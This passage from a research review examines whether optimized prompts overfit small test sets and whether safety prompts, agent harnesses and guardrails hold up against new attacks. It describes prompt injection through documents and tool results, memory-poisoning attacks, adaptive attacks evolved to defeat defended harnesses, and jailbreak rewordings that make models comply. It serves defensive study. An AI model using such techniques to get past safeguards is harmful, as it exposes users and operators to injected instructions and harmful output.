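| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with a 16-item selection set, GEPA's selection score improved by twice the real improvement. Yet the real improvement was as large as with 256 items. Each candidate needs fewer scored answers with a small set, so GEPA could try many more candidates. After 2,250 scored answers, it had 91 candidates with the small set and 9 with the large one. Trying more candidates apparently made up for choosing among them less reliably.

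MIPROv2 had no such compensation, because it chose from the same pool of instructions in both conditions. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain but required sixteen times as much evaluation. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt because it came first in order.

GEPA also did poorly at improving a prompt it had already optimized. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

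These results concern the scores that GEPA and MIPROv2 use internally. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

### Seventeen edited prompts

Overstatement was smaller in a study that tried far fewer candidates. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. Each run made at most three revisions, one per round. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

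The gap between selection and test gains varied widely across tasks. On six general-knowledge subjects, the gains were almost equal, at 2.9 points on selection and 2.6 on test. On the other tasks, they were 15.0 and 8.9. The worst results came from classifying statements as hearsay under US law, where selection gains of 12 and 20 points became test changes of −2 and +2. Much more of the gain carried over on the privacy task from GEPA's original tests, which is the task closest to safety. For one model, a selection gain of 13.3 points became a test gain of 10.5, and for the other, 23.3 became 26.3. Each of these tests had fewer than 70 items, and every run used a single random seed.

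Selection by luck could have had little effect in this study, because there were at most three revisions to choose from and eight of the runs returned the last one. However, from the second round onward, the model writing the prompts also saw results from the selection set, so it could tailor its rules to those items. Mitra and Mahmud told it not to reuse any scenario it had been shown, then searched the finished prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the benchmarks. Sixteen of 19 prompts had none, and the other three had only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template. Direct copying therefore doesn't explain the lost gains, but the check would miss a paraphrase. In a separate trial, they deliberately gave the model test items as feedback, and test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when those items were hidden.

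Mitra and Mahmud also counted how many individual answers changed. On one hearsay test, the optimized prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, a net loss of one. Some of these changes may be random variation, since the same prompt can give different answers when run again. But in a safety suite, the refusal rate could hold steady while the optimized prompt stops refusing one kind of harm and starts refusing another.

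### A research agent with a memorized answer key

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA on an agent that searches a document collection and writes reports with citations. A score from 0 to 1 combined answer correctness with citation quality, and language models did much of the judging. The feedback and selection sets had 24 tasks each, and the test set had 500. No topic appeared in more than one set.

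The winning prompt improved the score by 0.202 on the selection set and 0.079 on the test set. In two repeat searches, the selection gains were 0.290 and 0.147, and the corresponding test gains were 0.130 and 0.112. Each test gain was clearly above zero, so the optimizer found real improvements in all three searches. The overstatement, which is the selection gain minus the test gain, varied almost fivefold, from 0.035 to 0.160.

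Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstatement mainly to choosing the best score from a small, noisy set. Nearly half of the first winning prompt, by word count, was a list of feedback questions with their answers, but this list probably didn't inflate the score. The selection tasks covered other topics, so the list couldn't answer them directly. In a separate test on the 24 questions whose answers the prompt could have contained, it gained only 0.090 over the seed, about the same as on new topics.

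By a rough estimate from their figures, luck could explain much of the first search's 0.123 overstatement of the gain, though perhaps not all of it. Changes in score varied so much between test tasks that an average gain over 24 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.065. If the search's six new candidates were equally good and had independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.08 better than it was. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, Hu and Tang similarly found that it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what their formula for selection by luck predicted.

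When Lumer and colleagues ran the search with separate comments on each aspect of the citations as feedback, the test score rose by 0.075, but it fell by 0.021 when the feedback was only a single overall score. This result runs counter to the worst-case theory, in which more detailed feedback permits more overfitting. The sizes of the changes are uncertain because each condition had only two runs. Comments that explain why an answer failed may help the prompt writer find a general rule.

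### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

A small selection set can also fail to separate a better prompt from a worse one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimized the prompts of three language-model judges that vote on whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Two of the optimized sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original set. On 120 held-out examples, the original set scored 53.3%. One optimized set scored 59.2%, so its improvement was probably real, but the other scored 50.8% and may have been worse than the original.

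The tie is unsurprising, since an 8-point difference is two examples in 24. The size of the difference is also less certain than it looks, because these were the best and worst of seven alternatives on the held-out examples, and comparing extremes exaggerates the difference. Ji also found that the original prompts' score varied by about 3 points between runs. On a second set of 120 examples, the better alternative again beat the original, by 5.0 points.

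### A loop with no visible gap

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) reports a more reassuring case. Three differently worded prompts extracted the same information from hospital discharge notes, such as whether a patient had kidney injury. An automatic loop rewrote one prompt wherever its answers kept diverging from those of the other two. On the 150 notes used for the rewriting, the targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. Murin then locked the prompts and tested them once on 150 new notes. The typical agreement between prompts, corrected for chance, was 0.70 on both sets.

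This is weaker evidence against overfitting than it first appears. The loop ran for only two rounds and changed one of the three prompts. The final comparison averages over many kinds of information and all pairs of prompts, so it could miss a problem in the answers that the loop targeted. It also measures agreement between the prompts rather than accuracy. The result fits the other studies in one respect, because a short search on 150 notes, each with many answers to compare, is less likely to pick a prompt that scored well by chance than a long search on 16 questions.

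### Why heavily reused benchmarks have often held up

The image benchmarks mentioned earlier are the best-known case of reuse that did little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested a broad range of models on new images for one of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 4% to 10%. The newest models lost less accuracy than the older ones. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most reuse.

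A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found the same pattern on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models scored lower on new test images but kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The original scores were therefore inflated, but the gains between models were not overstated. The paper attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

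Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little overfitting in competitions on the website Kaggle. Teams could check a public ranking repeatedly, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. Automatic tuning of a model's settings also looks fairly safe. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined many such searches and found that in about 60% of runs, the final choice did no worse on test data than any earlier favourite.

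Test set size is part of the explanation. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that the typical error of a test score shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and that machine learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand. With 50 items, the error would be about 14 times as large as with ten thousand.

Bertran and colleagues also used large validation sets, with at least 5,000 examples in most cases. In one experiment, AI agents that learned only whether each new model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. This restriction guarantees a limit on how far a model's score can differ from its true accuracy, even though the agents reuse the data. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, the limit is 2.4 points for the first accepted model and 4.7 points for the seventh. For a suite of 50 requests, the same formula would give limits of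 24 and 47 points.

### What should carry over to a safety suite

The effect of size should carry over to safety suites, because it comes from having a small sample, whatever the test covers. A suite of 20 to 50 requests falls in the range where Hu and Tang measured large overstatements, while one with thousands of requests is closer to the image benchmarks. But if a suite contains many variants of each request, and a prompt tends to pass or fail on all of them together, the suite provides less information than the same number of unrelated requests would.

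The overstatement in points probably won't carry over to safety suites, because luck adds less to refusal rates that are already close to 100%. On 50 requests, the standard deviation is about 7 points for a prompt that truly refuses half of them and 2 points for one that refuses 98%. The 1.5B model in Hu and Tang's study started at 10.5% on TREC, which left far more room for inflation than a typical safety suite would.

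GEPA's runs on GSM8K are a better guide, because the model already solved about 95% of the problems before optimization. With 16 selection items, the final prompt's score was only 3.6 points too high, but those figures imply an apparent failure rate of about 2% when the true rate was about 6%. The selection score also showed an improvement when the prompt had become slightly worse. Ties are also more common when scores are nearly perfect.

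None of these studies could have measured changes in rare failures. If a prompt's failure rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, Hu and Tang's 600 held-out items would contain about three extra failures, too few to distinguish from chance. Their tasks also weighted every mistake equally, although one answer about a nerve agent may matter more than many minor lapses. An average overstatement near zero would therefore be weak evidence about rare or severe failures.

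Safety suites that test whether a model refuses or answers a mixture of harmful and harmless requests may be more vulnerable to overfitting because each request has only two possible answers. TREC has 50 and Banking77 has 77. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that the worst possible bias from reusing a test set is larger with two possible answers than with many. Hearsay, the only two-answer task in Mitra and Mahmud's study, had some of the largest overstatements, but the runs were too few and too small to show that the number of answers was the reason.

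Developers also tend to track several safety scores at once, perhaps one for each type of harm and one for refusals of harmless requests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses tests with several criteria that developers may weight as they like. With a small, fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would require about ten times as many items instead of twice as many. The paper also describes simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks, which challenge the view that a test can be safely reused if developers respond mainly to clear improvements.

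Incentives may matter too. Kaggle teams gained nothing by overfitting the public ranking, because another test set decided the prizes. A team that must pass a safety suite before release has more reason to target the suite itself, and the incentive is similar when a prompt optimizer is set only to raise the score. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study often overfitted badly when they were given both the access and the instructions to do so.

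The largest difference is that people may deliberately look for harmful requests that a prompt fails to refuse. The held-out items in all these studies came from ordinary datasets and were not chosen to defeat the optimized prompt. An attacker can try different wordings until one works, then reuse it. A prompt that refuses 99% of fresh requests from the suite's source, matching its selection score, could still fail every time against that wording.

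## Do prompts optimized for safety hold up on requests the search never saw?

Prompts and harnesses optimized for safety usually stay safer than their seeds on new tests, but much of the advantage can disappear when the attack changes. In the clearest measurement, an optimized prompt lowered the success rate of a familiar attack on one model by 80 points, but lowered that of an adapted version by only 34. The evidence comes from six studies from 2025 and 2026, all using safety tests rather than ordinary tasks. Most of it concerns agents that encounter hidden instructions in documents or tool results, rather than users who ask directly for something harmful. None of the studies varied suite size or search length on its own, so they can't show whether Hu and Tang's findings about those factors apply to refusal.

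Shortly before these studies, three methods from 2024 automatically optimized safety prompts using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the model's output. These methods, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), required access to the model's internals, and the resulting prompts were often unreadable. The newer searches need only the model's answers, and most produce rules that a person can read and check.

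### Fresh tasks and a second benchmark

Qu and colleagues took 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, used 15 to improve their agent's harness, and reserved the other 185 for the final evaluation. In each of 20 rounds, the agent attempted the 15 tasks without an attack and under five kinds of attack, including poisoned context, tampered tools and planted memories. It attempted each task twice under each condition, which gave 180 records per round from only 15 tasks. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the failures and proposed edits, which then went through a validity check for exploiting the scoring or simply removing useful abilities. The search kept a new harness only if it was safer on the 15 tasks and no less useful. It kept one in five rounds, the last of which was round 17.

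The Agent-SafetyBench results given earlier, in which attack success fell from the seed's 8.6% to 5.5%, seem to come from tasks the search never saw, although Qu and colleagues label them "held-in". The paper reserves 185 tasks for the final evaluation, and the percentages for both harnesses fit 184 tasks under each attack, not all 200. If 184 tasks were used, successful attacks fell from 79 to 50 out of 920. The kinds of attack were the same as in the search, so this is a test on new items from the same source. It indicates that the search produced a real gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain on the 15 search tasks was lost on the new ones.

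AgentHarm, which supplied no tasks to the search, is a harder test that focuses on the misuse of agents for harmful multi-step tasks. The agent refused 33.5% of these requests with no defense, 78.4% with the seed harness, and 86.4% with the final harness. The benchmark's harm score, where lower is safer, fell from 51.9% to 19.8% and then to 9.8%. The result covers more than one level of newness, because the source and many of the subjects were new and the emphasis was on harmful requests rather than hidden attacks. It doesn't test the move from chat to tools, because the search already used agents with tools.

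On AgentHarm, as on Agent-SafetyBench, most of the improvement came from the seed harness, which had only a generic system prompt, a few rules, one memory entry and a generic tool policy. Refusal rose by 52.9 points, of which the seed harness accounted for 44.9 and the search for the other 8, or about 15%. The search's gain is still useful, since it cut the share of harmful requests that the agent didn't refuse from 21.6% to 13.6%.

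The 8-point rise in refusals on AgentHarm is less certain than it looks. AgentHarm has 440 harmful tasks, but the published refusal rates fit a test of 176, in which refusals rose from 138 to 152. The benchmark contains four versions of each basic task, so the 14 extra refusals could come from as few as four basic tasks. Overfitting to the judge can't easily explain the rise, though. On Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the runs, so the edits might have fitted the harness to that model's judgements, but GPT-4o judged the AgentHarm results.

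Some of the learned rules could not have helped on AgentHarm. In one task used during the search, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent tried to install one. Agent-SafetyBench counts this as unsafe, so the search added a rule that lets the agent recommend apps but not install them. The rule is sensible but covers only one kind of action, so the gain on AgentHarm probably came from broader edits.

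The system prompt accounted for only part of the gain. When Qu and colleagues put the seed's system prompt back into the final harness, the average attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 5.5% to 7.0%. Restoring the seed's rules, tool policy or memory instead raised it to 6.4%, 7.3% or 7.7%, respectively. Each of these parts therefore contributed about as much as the prompt, and the gains from a search limited to the prompt might not have carried over as well.

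### The same prompt against a stronger attack

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants with long-term memory, better measures what happens when the attack changes. It examined attacks in which a document contains hidden instructions to save a false memory about the user. The memory can influence conversations long after the document is gone. As one defence, the study used GEPA to optimize a block of text at the end of the system prompt, starting from a short hand-written block that told the assistant not to trust instructions in documents.

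The optimization ran in two stages, the first using an early, fairly weak version of the attack. The feedback set had 18 attacks and 6 legitimate requests to save something, and the selection set had 8 and 4. Each item ran on two models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, so there were 24 selection tests. The seed prompt handled 11 of them correctly, and the best candidate handled about 22.

For the second stage, Pulipaka and colleagues switched to a stronger attack and collected a new selection set, again with 24 tests. The prompt that had just scored about 22 out of 24 now scored 6, so it stopped at most 6 of the 20 attacks in the new set. The tests were also new, but the stronger attack probably explains most of a drop this large. They then continued the search from this prompt, tried 13 candidates, and found one that handled all 24 tests correctly.

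The final prompt scored perfectly on the second selection set but did not block every attack on held-out samples. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on 100 such samples with a third version of the attack, which they had optimized with knowledge of the defence. GPT-5.4 wrote to memory in 1% of cases, compared with 86% under the seed prompt, and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 38%, compared with 94%. Both models still saved something in response to all 60 legitimate requests, so the prompt had not simply disabled memory.

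Kimi-K2.5's result is surprising because the search used that model. The final prompt blocked all ten attacks on Kimi-K2.5 in the second selection set. If its true failure rate on those attacks were 38%, it would have had a 0.8% chance of blocking all ten. Choosing from 13 candidates makes a lucky result more likely, but the change of attack is still the more likely explanation.

A larger test can separate the strength of the new attack from the loss of the optimized prompt's advantage. It tried the finished prompt on six models against two versions of the attack, the one from the second stage and the adapted one. The search had used at most 76 attack samples, so most of the 700 test samples must have been new. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that planted the intended memory, on the 500 samples about beliefs, preferences and conversation. It leaves out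 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saved none of the false memories under the optimized prompt.

| | Attack from the search: seed → optimized | Reduction | Adapted attack: seed → optimized | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% → 0.0% | 96.8 points | 93.2% → 2.6% | 90.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% → 1.2% | 93.4 points | 90.4% → 15.2% | 75.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4% → 0.4% | 89.0 points | 96.6% → 25.2% | 71.4 points |
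| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6% → 6.2% | 80.4 points | 98.8% → 64.6% | 34.2 points |

The optimized prompt beat the seed in every row, so it had learned something that worked beyond the original attack. But its advantage shrank by 6 points on GPT-5.4, about 18 on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and 46 on Kimi-K2.6. The adapted attack was not simply harder for every prompt, because on both GPT models it did slightly worse than the original against the seed. (The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which would make the loss there about 14 points.)

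These figures measure more than ordinary overfitting, because the adapted attack came from a search that had access to the defended prompts' format and was designed to get past them. The prompts might have resisted an unrelated attack in a new document more easily. The attack also stayed within one family, hidden instructions to save a memory, so the test provides little evidence about other techniques.

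The wording of the optimized prompt may explain the mixed result. Its main rule is general and lets the assistant save something only if the user's own typed message asks for it. Another part describes the usual form of the attacks in the search, and an attack that takes a different form could avoid this description. Pulipaka and colleagues had tried to prevent narrow rules by telling the prompt-revising model to write general ones and not to copy phrases from the attacks. They also penalized prompts longer than 1,200 characters, though the final prompt had 1,974.

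A hand-written alternative held up better on some models. It marked where each document began and ended and reminded the model not to trust anything in between. On Kimi-K2.6, the original attack succeeded 4.8% of the time and the adapted one 3.2%. On GPT-5.5, the rates were 4.6% and 4.8%. These results may have changed so little because the defence wasn't developed by searching against a particular attack. However, the adapted attack still succeeded 67.4% of the time on DeepSeek V4-Pro and 84.0% on GPT-5.4. The optimized prompt was far better on both.

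### Attacks designed to defeat secure harnesses

Pulipaka and colleagues changed the attack twice by hand. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, automated that step. Their method first searches for a safer harness, which here means a complete program that can add planning steps, checks and extra model calls. It then searches for new attacks that defeat the safest harnesses, and uses those attacks in another search for a harness.

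The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark of prompt injection through outside material such as web pages. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 wrote the new harnesses. Of 560 attacks, 282 (50.4%) succeeded with the initial harness and 17 (3.0%) with the selected one. The agent also completed slightly more of the users' tasks under attack with the selected harness, 219 instead of 202.

The 3.0% is a selection score. The search ran candidates on the benchmark's 560 attacks, used the results to choose which ones to develop further, and showed records of the runs to the model that wrote the next candidate. The same attacks were therefore used for both feedback and selection, and Wang and colleagues describe no held-out portion. They recognize that repeated optimization against one attack family may produce a defence specific to the benchmark. In some runs, an automatic check rejected any harness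 that contained benchmark identifiers or copied attack text, and for earlier runs they checked the selected harnesses afterwards. Neither check rules out a rule that fits only these attacks but doesn't copy their wording.

Luck can't account for much of this improvement. A harness that truly let through 10% of similar attacks would fail on average 56 times in 560, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 17 would be extremely unlikely even as the best result among hundreds of candidates. But this calculation assumes the attacks are independent, and they aren't, because AgentDyn makes its 560 cases by combining 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals. Rules that recognize those 28 goals could stop all 560 attacks without stopping attacks that have other goals.

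The search for new attacks tested part of this concern by changing only the text of the injected instructions and keeping the user's task, the attacker's goal and the tools the same. The new attacks are paraphrases or new attack styles, depending on how much the text changed. The search started from cases that a harness had handled safely and usefully, and it found 82 different attacks that succeeded while still letting the agent finish the user's task.

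Wang and colleagues then replayed the 82 attacks, unchanged, against four harnesses. Forty-three of them succeeded against all four. That figure needs some care because one of the four was the initial harness, which had no special defence. The results for each were:

| | Successful attacks out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Initial harness | 70 (85%) |
| Evolved harness 48 | 66 (80%) |
| Evolved harness 90 | 65 (79%) |
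| Evolved harness 113 | 54 (66%) |

Against these attacks, the evolved harnesses were only 5 to 20 points better than the initial one. The 66% to 80% success rate can't be generalized to all new attacks, because this sample was unusually difficult. The search looked specifically for weaknesses in good harnesses and kept only attacks that had already defeated a harness. Still, such weaknesses were widespread, and an attacker who got past one evolved harness could often use the same text against another.

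The final stage added the 82 attacks to the tests used in the search for a better harness, so they were no longer held out. Even so, the resulting harnesses resisted them less well than the original benchmark attacks. Wang and colleagues moved four evolved harnesses to another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further changes. One harness lowered the success rate of the benchmark attacks from 32.1% to 0.9%, and that of the newer attacks from 71% to 18%. The newer attacks' success rate fell by more percentage points because it started much higher, but a developer who saw only the 0.9% would have missed attacks that still worked about one time in five.

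### Did the new attacks improve the search?

To test whether the new attacks helped, Wang and colleagues ran two searches from the same saved state, one with the new attacks and one without. Each had a budget of 128 more candidates. Among candidates at least as useful as the selected harness, the lowest attack success rate on the 560 benchmark attacks was 3.0% in the search with the new attacks and 26.1% in the search without them.

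This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The usefulness requirement was based on the harness that scored 3.0%, which apparently came from the search with new attacks, so the other search had to match that harness's particular combination of results on three measures. Under the looser requirement used during the searches, the two found almost the same number of acceptable harnesses, 37 and 38. Four of those from the search with new attacks had a success rate of 5.7% or less, compared with one from the other search. With only one search of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

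Both results also come from the original benchmark cases, so they measure how well each search did on attacks it had used. A further comparison comes closer to a held-out test. Wang and colleagues repeated the search, replacing the adaptive attacks, which were designed to defeat a harness, with an equal number generated by fixed rules. Both searches reached 3.0% on the benchmark, but their defences did not carry over equally well when the resulting harnesses were tested on both sets of extra attacks. Harnesses from the adaptive search did as well on the rule-generated attacks as harnesses developed against them, but the typical harness from the rule-based search did worse on the adaptive attacks.

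The benefit of evolution was smaller on Agent-SafetyBench, where the agent used a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. The share of unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but the helpfulness score on legitimate tasks also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%. These rates are not comparable with those of Qu and colleagues, who used a different model, judge and set of attacks on the first 200 tasks.

### When optimization adds little

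The searches described so far produced large gains on the tests they used. Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, found much less improvement when an attacker model generated every test conversation from scratch. They studied a commercial assistant that helps customers find satellite images and other map data. Using DSPy, a toolkit for optimizing prompts, they added worked examples of attacks to the system prompts. The attacker model held conversations of up to three turns with the assistant, adapting to its replies. It used eight types of attack, with 100 conversations per type before optimization and 100 after.

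The success rate of attempts to get the assistant to discuss unrelated subjects fell from 77% to 66%, the largest change among the eight types. The rates for the other seven rose or fell by at most 2 points, and the average across all eight fell only from 22.4% to 21.0%. Even the 11-point improvement could be chance, since the difference between two samples of this size has a standard error of about 6 points.

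These conversations were new, but most of the attacks were of types that the optimization was meant to address, so unfamiliar techniques can't explain the small gains. Two types, which tried to extract passwords and other confidential information, had never succeeded before optimization, so there was no room for improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute some of the other failures to the assistant's design. For example, its product recommender had no reasoning step that the examples could influence. Most of the attacks also concerned business rules, such as what to say about competitors, rather than serious harm.

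In a separate test, Gao and colleagues removed the explicit prohibitions from the prompt before optimizing it. The success rate of the off-topic attack then fell by 14 points to 60%, lower than with the full original prompt. Worked examples can apparently replace some hand-written rules.

### Gains that come from refusing more

A prompt can also do well on new attacks because it refuses more of everything. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, optimized a simple defence that places one example of an attack and a refusal before the user's message. For each of 23 models, they tested a fixed list of 220 such examples on 99 attacks and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate. They ran only one round of selection and did not rewrite the examples.

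They then tested the chosen examples on other models with 550 attacks from the same benchmark. Thirty of these were among the 99, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The test compared an example optimized for one randomly chosen model with randomly picked examples on another model. A judge that searched for common refusal phrases detected no advantage for the optimized example, while a language-model judge found a modest one. Because both the attacks and the model had changed, the test can't show which caused the loss.

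Helm and colleagues got better results by choosing an example from a model that behaved similarly. They compared models by their answers to a set of prompts and used the example optimized for the nearest one. This lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for an example from a model by the same provider. With the language-model judge, the reductions were much closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. These large reductions show that refusal examples affected new attacks, but much less of that effect depended on finding the best example.

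The defence also reduced the models' rate of helpful answers on 100 harmless prompts, from 73% to 41% according to the first judge and from 68% to 47% according to the second. In a test of 11 models on held-out attacks, refusals of harmless prompts rose about as much as successful attacks fell. The optimized examples had made the models more cautious in general, without making them noticeably better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The defence would have looked like a success on a suite that contained only harmful requests.

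### Results without new requests

Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts. For 21 of these prompts, they selected refusal examples from a list of 100, then tested the selected examples on 55 other prompts. The selected examples beat random ones on 91% of the test prompts. However, selection and testing used the same 99 attacks, so only the system prompts were new.

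The same quirks of a test can favour the same example many times. With an attack success rate of 40% and 100 equally good examples, luck could make the highest-scoring one look, on average, up to about 12 points better than it was. Any luck that comes from the choice of attacks would still favour that example when the system prompt changes. Ten of the 21 searches chose the same example. It may have been the best one, or it may have happened to suit the 99 attacks in the test, and only new attacks could show which.

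In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched for the best of 48 possible combinations of four optional safety instructions and three output filter settings on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The search ran 24 trials, each with 10 malware requests, 10 jailbreaks and 10 harmless prompts, then retested the best five combinations on 50 of each. Abdulkadir found that the search recovered settings similar to the best ones from a full test of all 48, in about an eighth of the time.

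That is evidence about the speed of the search, not about whether the model refuses unseen requests. The full test used the same sets of 50, and there was no further held-out set. Retesting the five finalists on more prompts reduces the effect of luck in the small trials, but choosing a winner among them means the larger sets are also used for selection.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The same classifier ran the filter and judged the results, each time using the user's prompt and the answer. At the tightest filter setting, the system substituted a stock refusal for every answer the classifier rated more likely harmful than not. Yet at that setting, with no safety instructions added, the classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreaks as successful. It may have been responding to the attack text rather than the answer. If so, the search was partly optimizing against the classifier's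 errors, and a held-out set scored by the same classifier would not have revealed the problem.

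## Does refusal of known requests carry over to new wordings and attack styles?

A system that refuses a list of harmful requests usually refuses most plain rewordings too, but its score can fall sharply when new requests use a different attack technique. The evidence comes from safety tests that involved no prompt optimization, so an optimized prompt starts with this drop, and overfitting may add to it. In the most striking case, a guardrail correctly judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections but 33.8% of newly written ones, although the new prompts were also harder.

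### Public and newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails, which label messages as safe or harmful instead of refusing them. The tests used 1,300 public prompts, made up of 500 harmless ones, 100 plain harmful requests and 700 jailbreaks. Young wrote another 145 prompts for the study, 135 of them harmful. Many of the harmful ones presented the request as research or company business.

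The table shows the share of prompts that each guardrail judged correctly. It leaves out the tenth guardrail, which caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall.

| | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Gap on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 54 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
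| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The last column is a correction, calculated from Young's overall scores, that leaves out the harmless prompts. These made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one, so a guardrail that let everything through would score much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B came close to this, passing 97% of harmless prompts and catching 22% of harmful ones, and its 26-point gap nearly disappears after the correction. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set, and Qwen3Guard's gap stays above 50 points throughout its range.

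### Contamination, difficulty and a small sample

Young suggests that some guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The change in ranking is consistent with this explanation. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B about 82%, but on the new set Granite classified 68 of 145 prompts correctly and Qwen3Guard 49. If the new prompts were just harder for every guardrail, Qwen3Guard should have kept its lead. However, the reversal could also arise without contamination if Granite were better at detecting professional pretexts.

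Difficulty probably explains a large part of the gap, because the attack technique made a big difference even among the public prompts. Averaged over all ten guardrails, the error rate on public prompts was 9% to 28% for the various types of plain harmful request and at least 27 points higher, at 55% to 57%, for the two collections of jailbreaks. On the new prompts, it was 77% for those framed as research and 97% for those framed as business.

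The small size of the new set can't account for a gap of more than 50 points, since Young puts the margin of error at 8.2 points. The small sample does make close comparisons between guardrails unreliable, and the effective sample is smaller than 145 because more than half of the prompts use one of two pretexts. Young also wrote the prompts expecting these styles to succeed. Some of the labels may be debatable, too. One printed example of a new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). That is a reasonable question, and a guardrail would arguably be right to let it through.

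A guardrail can have a small gap because it had little accuracy to lose. The figures therefore give little support to Young's argument that guardrails with small gaps may be better choices for deployment, even if their overall scores are lower. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it got half of the harmful prompts and a third of the harmless ones wrong. It explicitly passed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts, so most of its errors on them were replies without a usable verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

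In another experiment, Young gave five of the guardrails seven different sets of instructions and reran all the prompts with each set. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, the smallest range of the five, yet it had the largest gap between public and new prompts. Stable accuracy across instructions on the same test items is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle new requests.

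### Rewording the same request

Young's new prompts changed the subject, source and technique all at once. Studies of rewording keep the harmful aim the same, which isolates one of these changes.

In the best-known early results, from 2024, a study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion put requests into the past tense, such as asking how people used to write phishing emails, and the SORRY-Bench benchmark added persuasive arguments. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) treats as well established that both kinds of change make models comply more often. It also finds that rewording has opposite effects on models and the monitors placed in front of them, so the monitors are weakest where the model is most compliant. It attributes this partly to monitors mistaking explicit wording for harm, which would also help explain why guardrails missed Young's politely framed requests.

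Neutral rewording has a smaller average effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and wrote four other versions of each:

- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some of its noun phrases in Chinese
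- an indirect or hypothetical question

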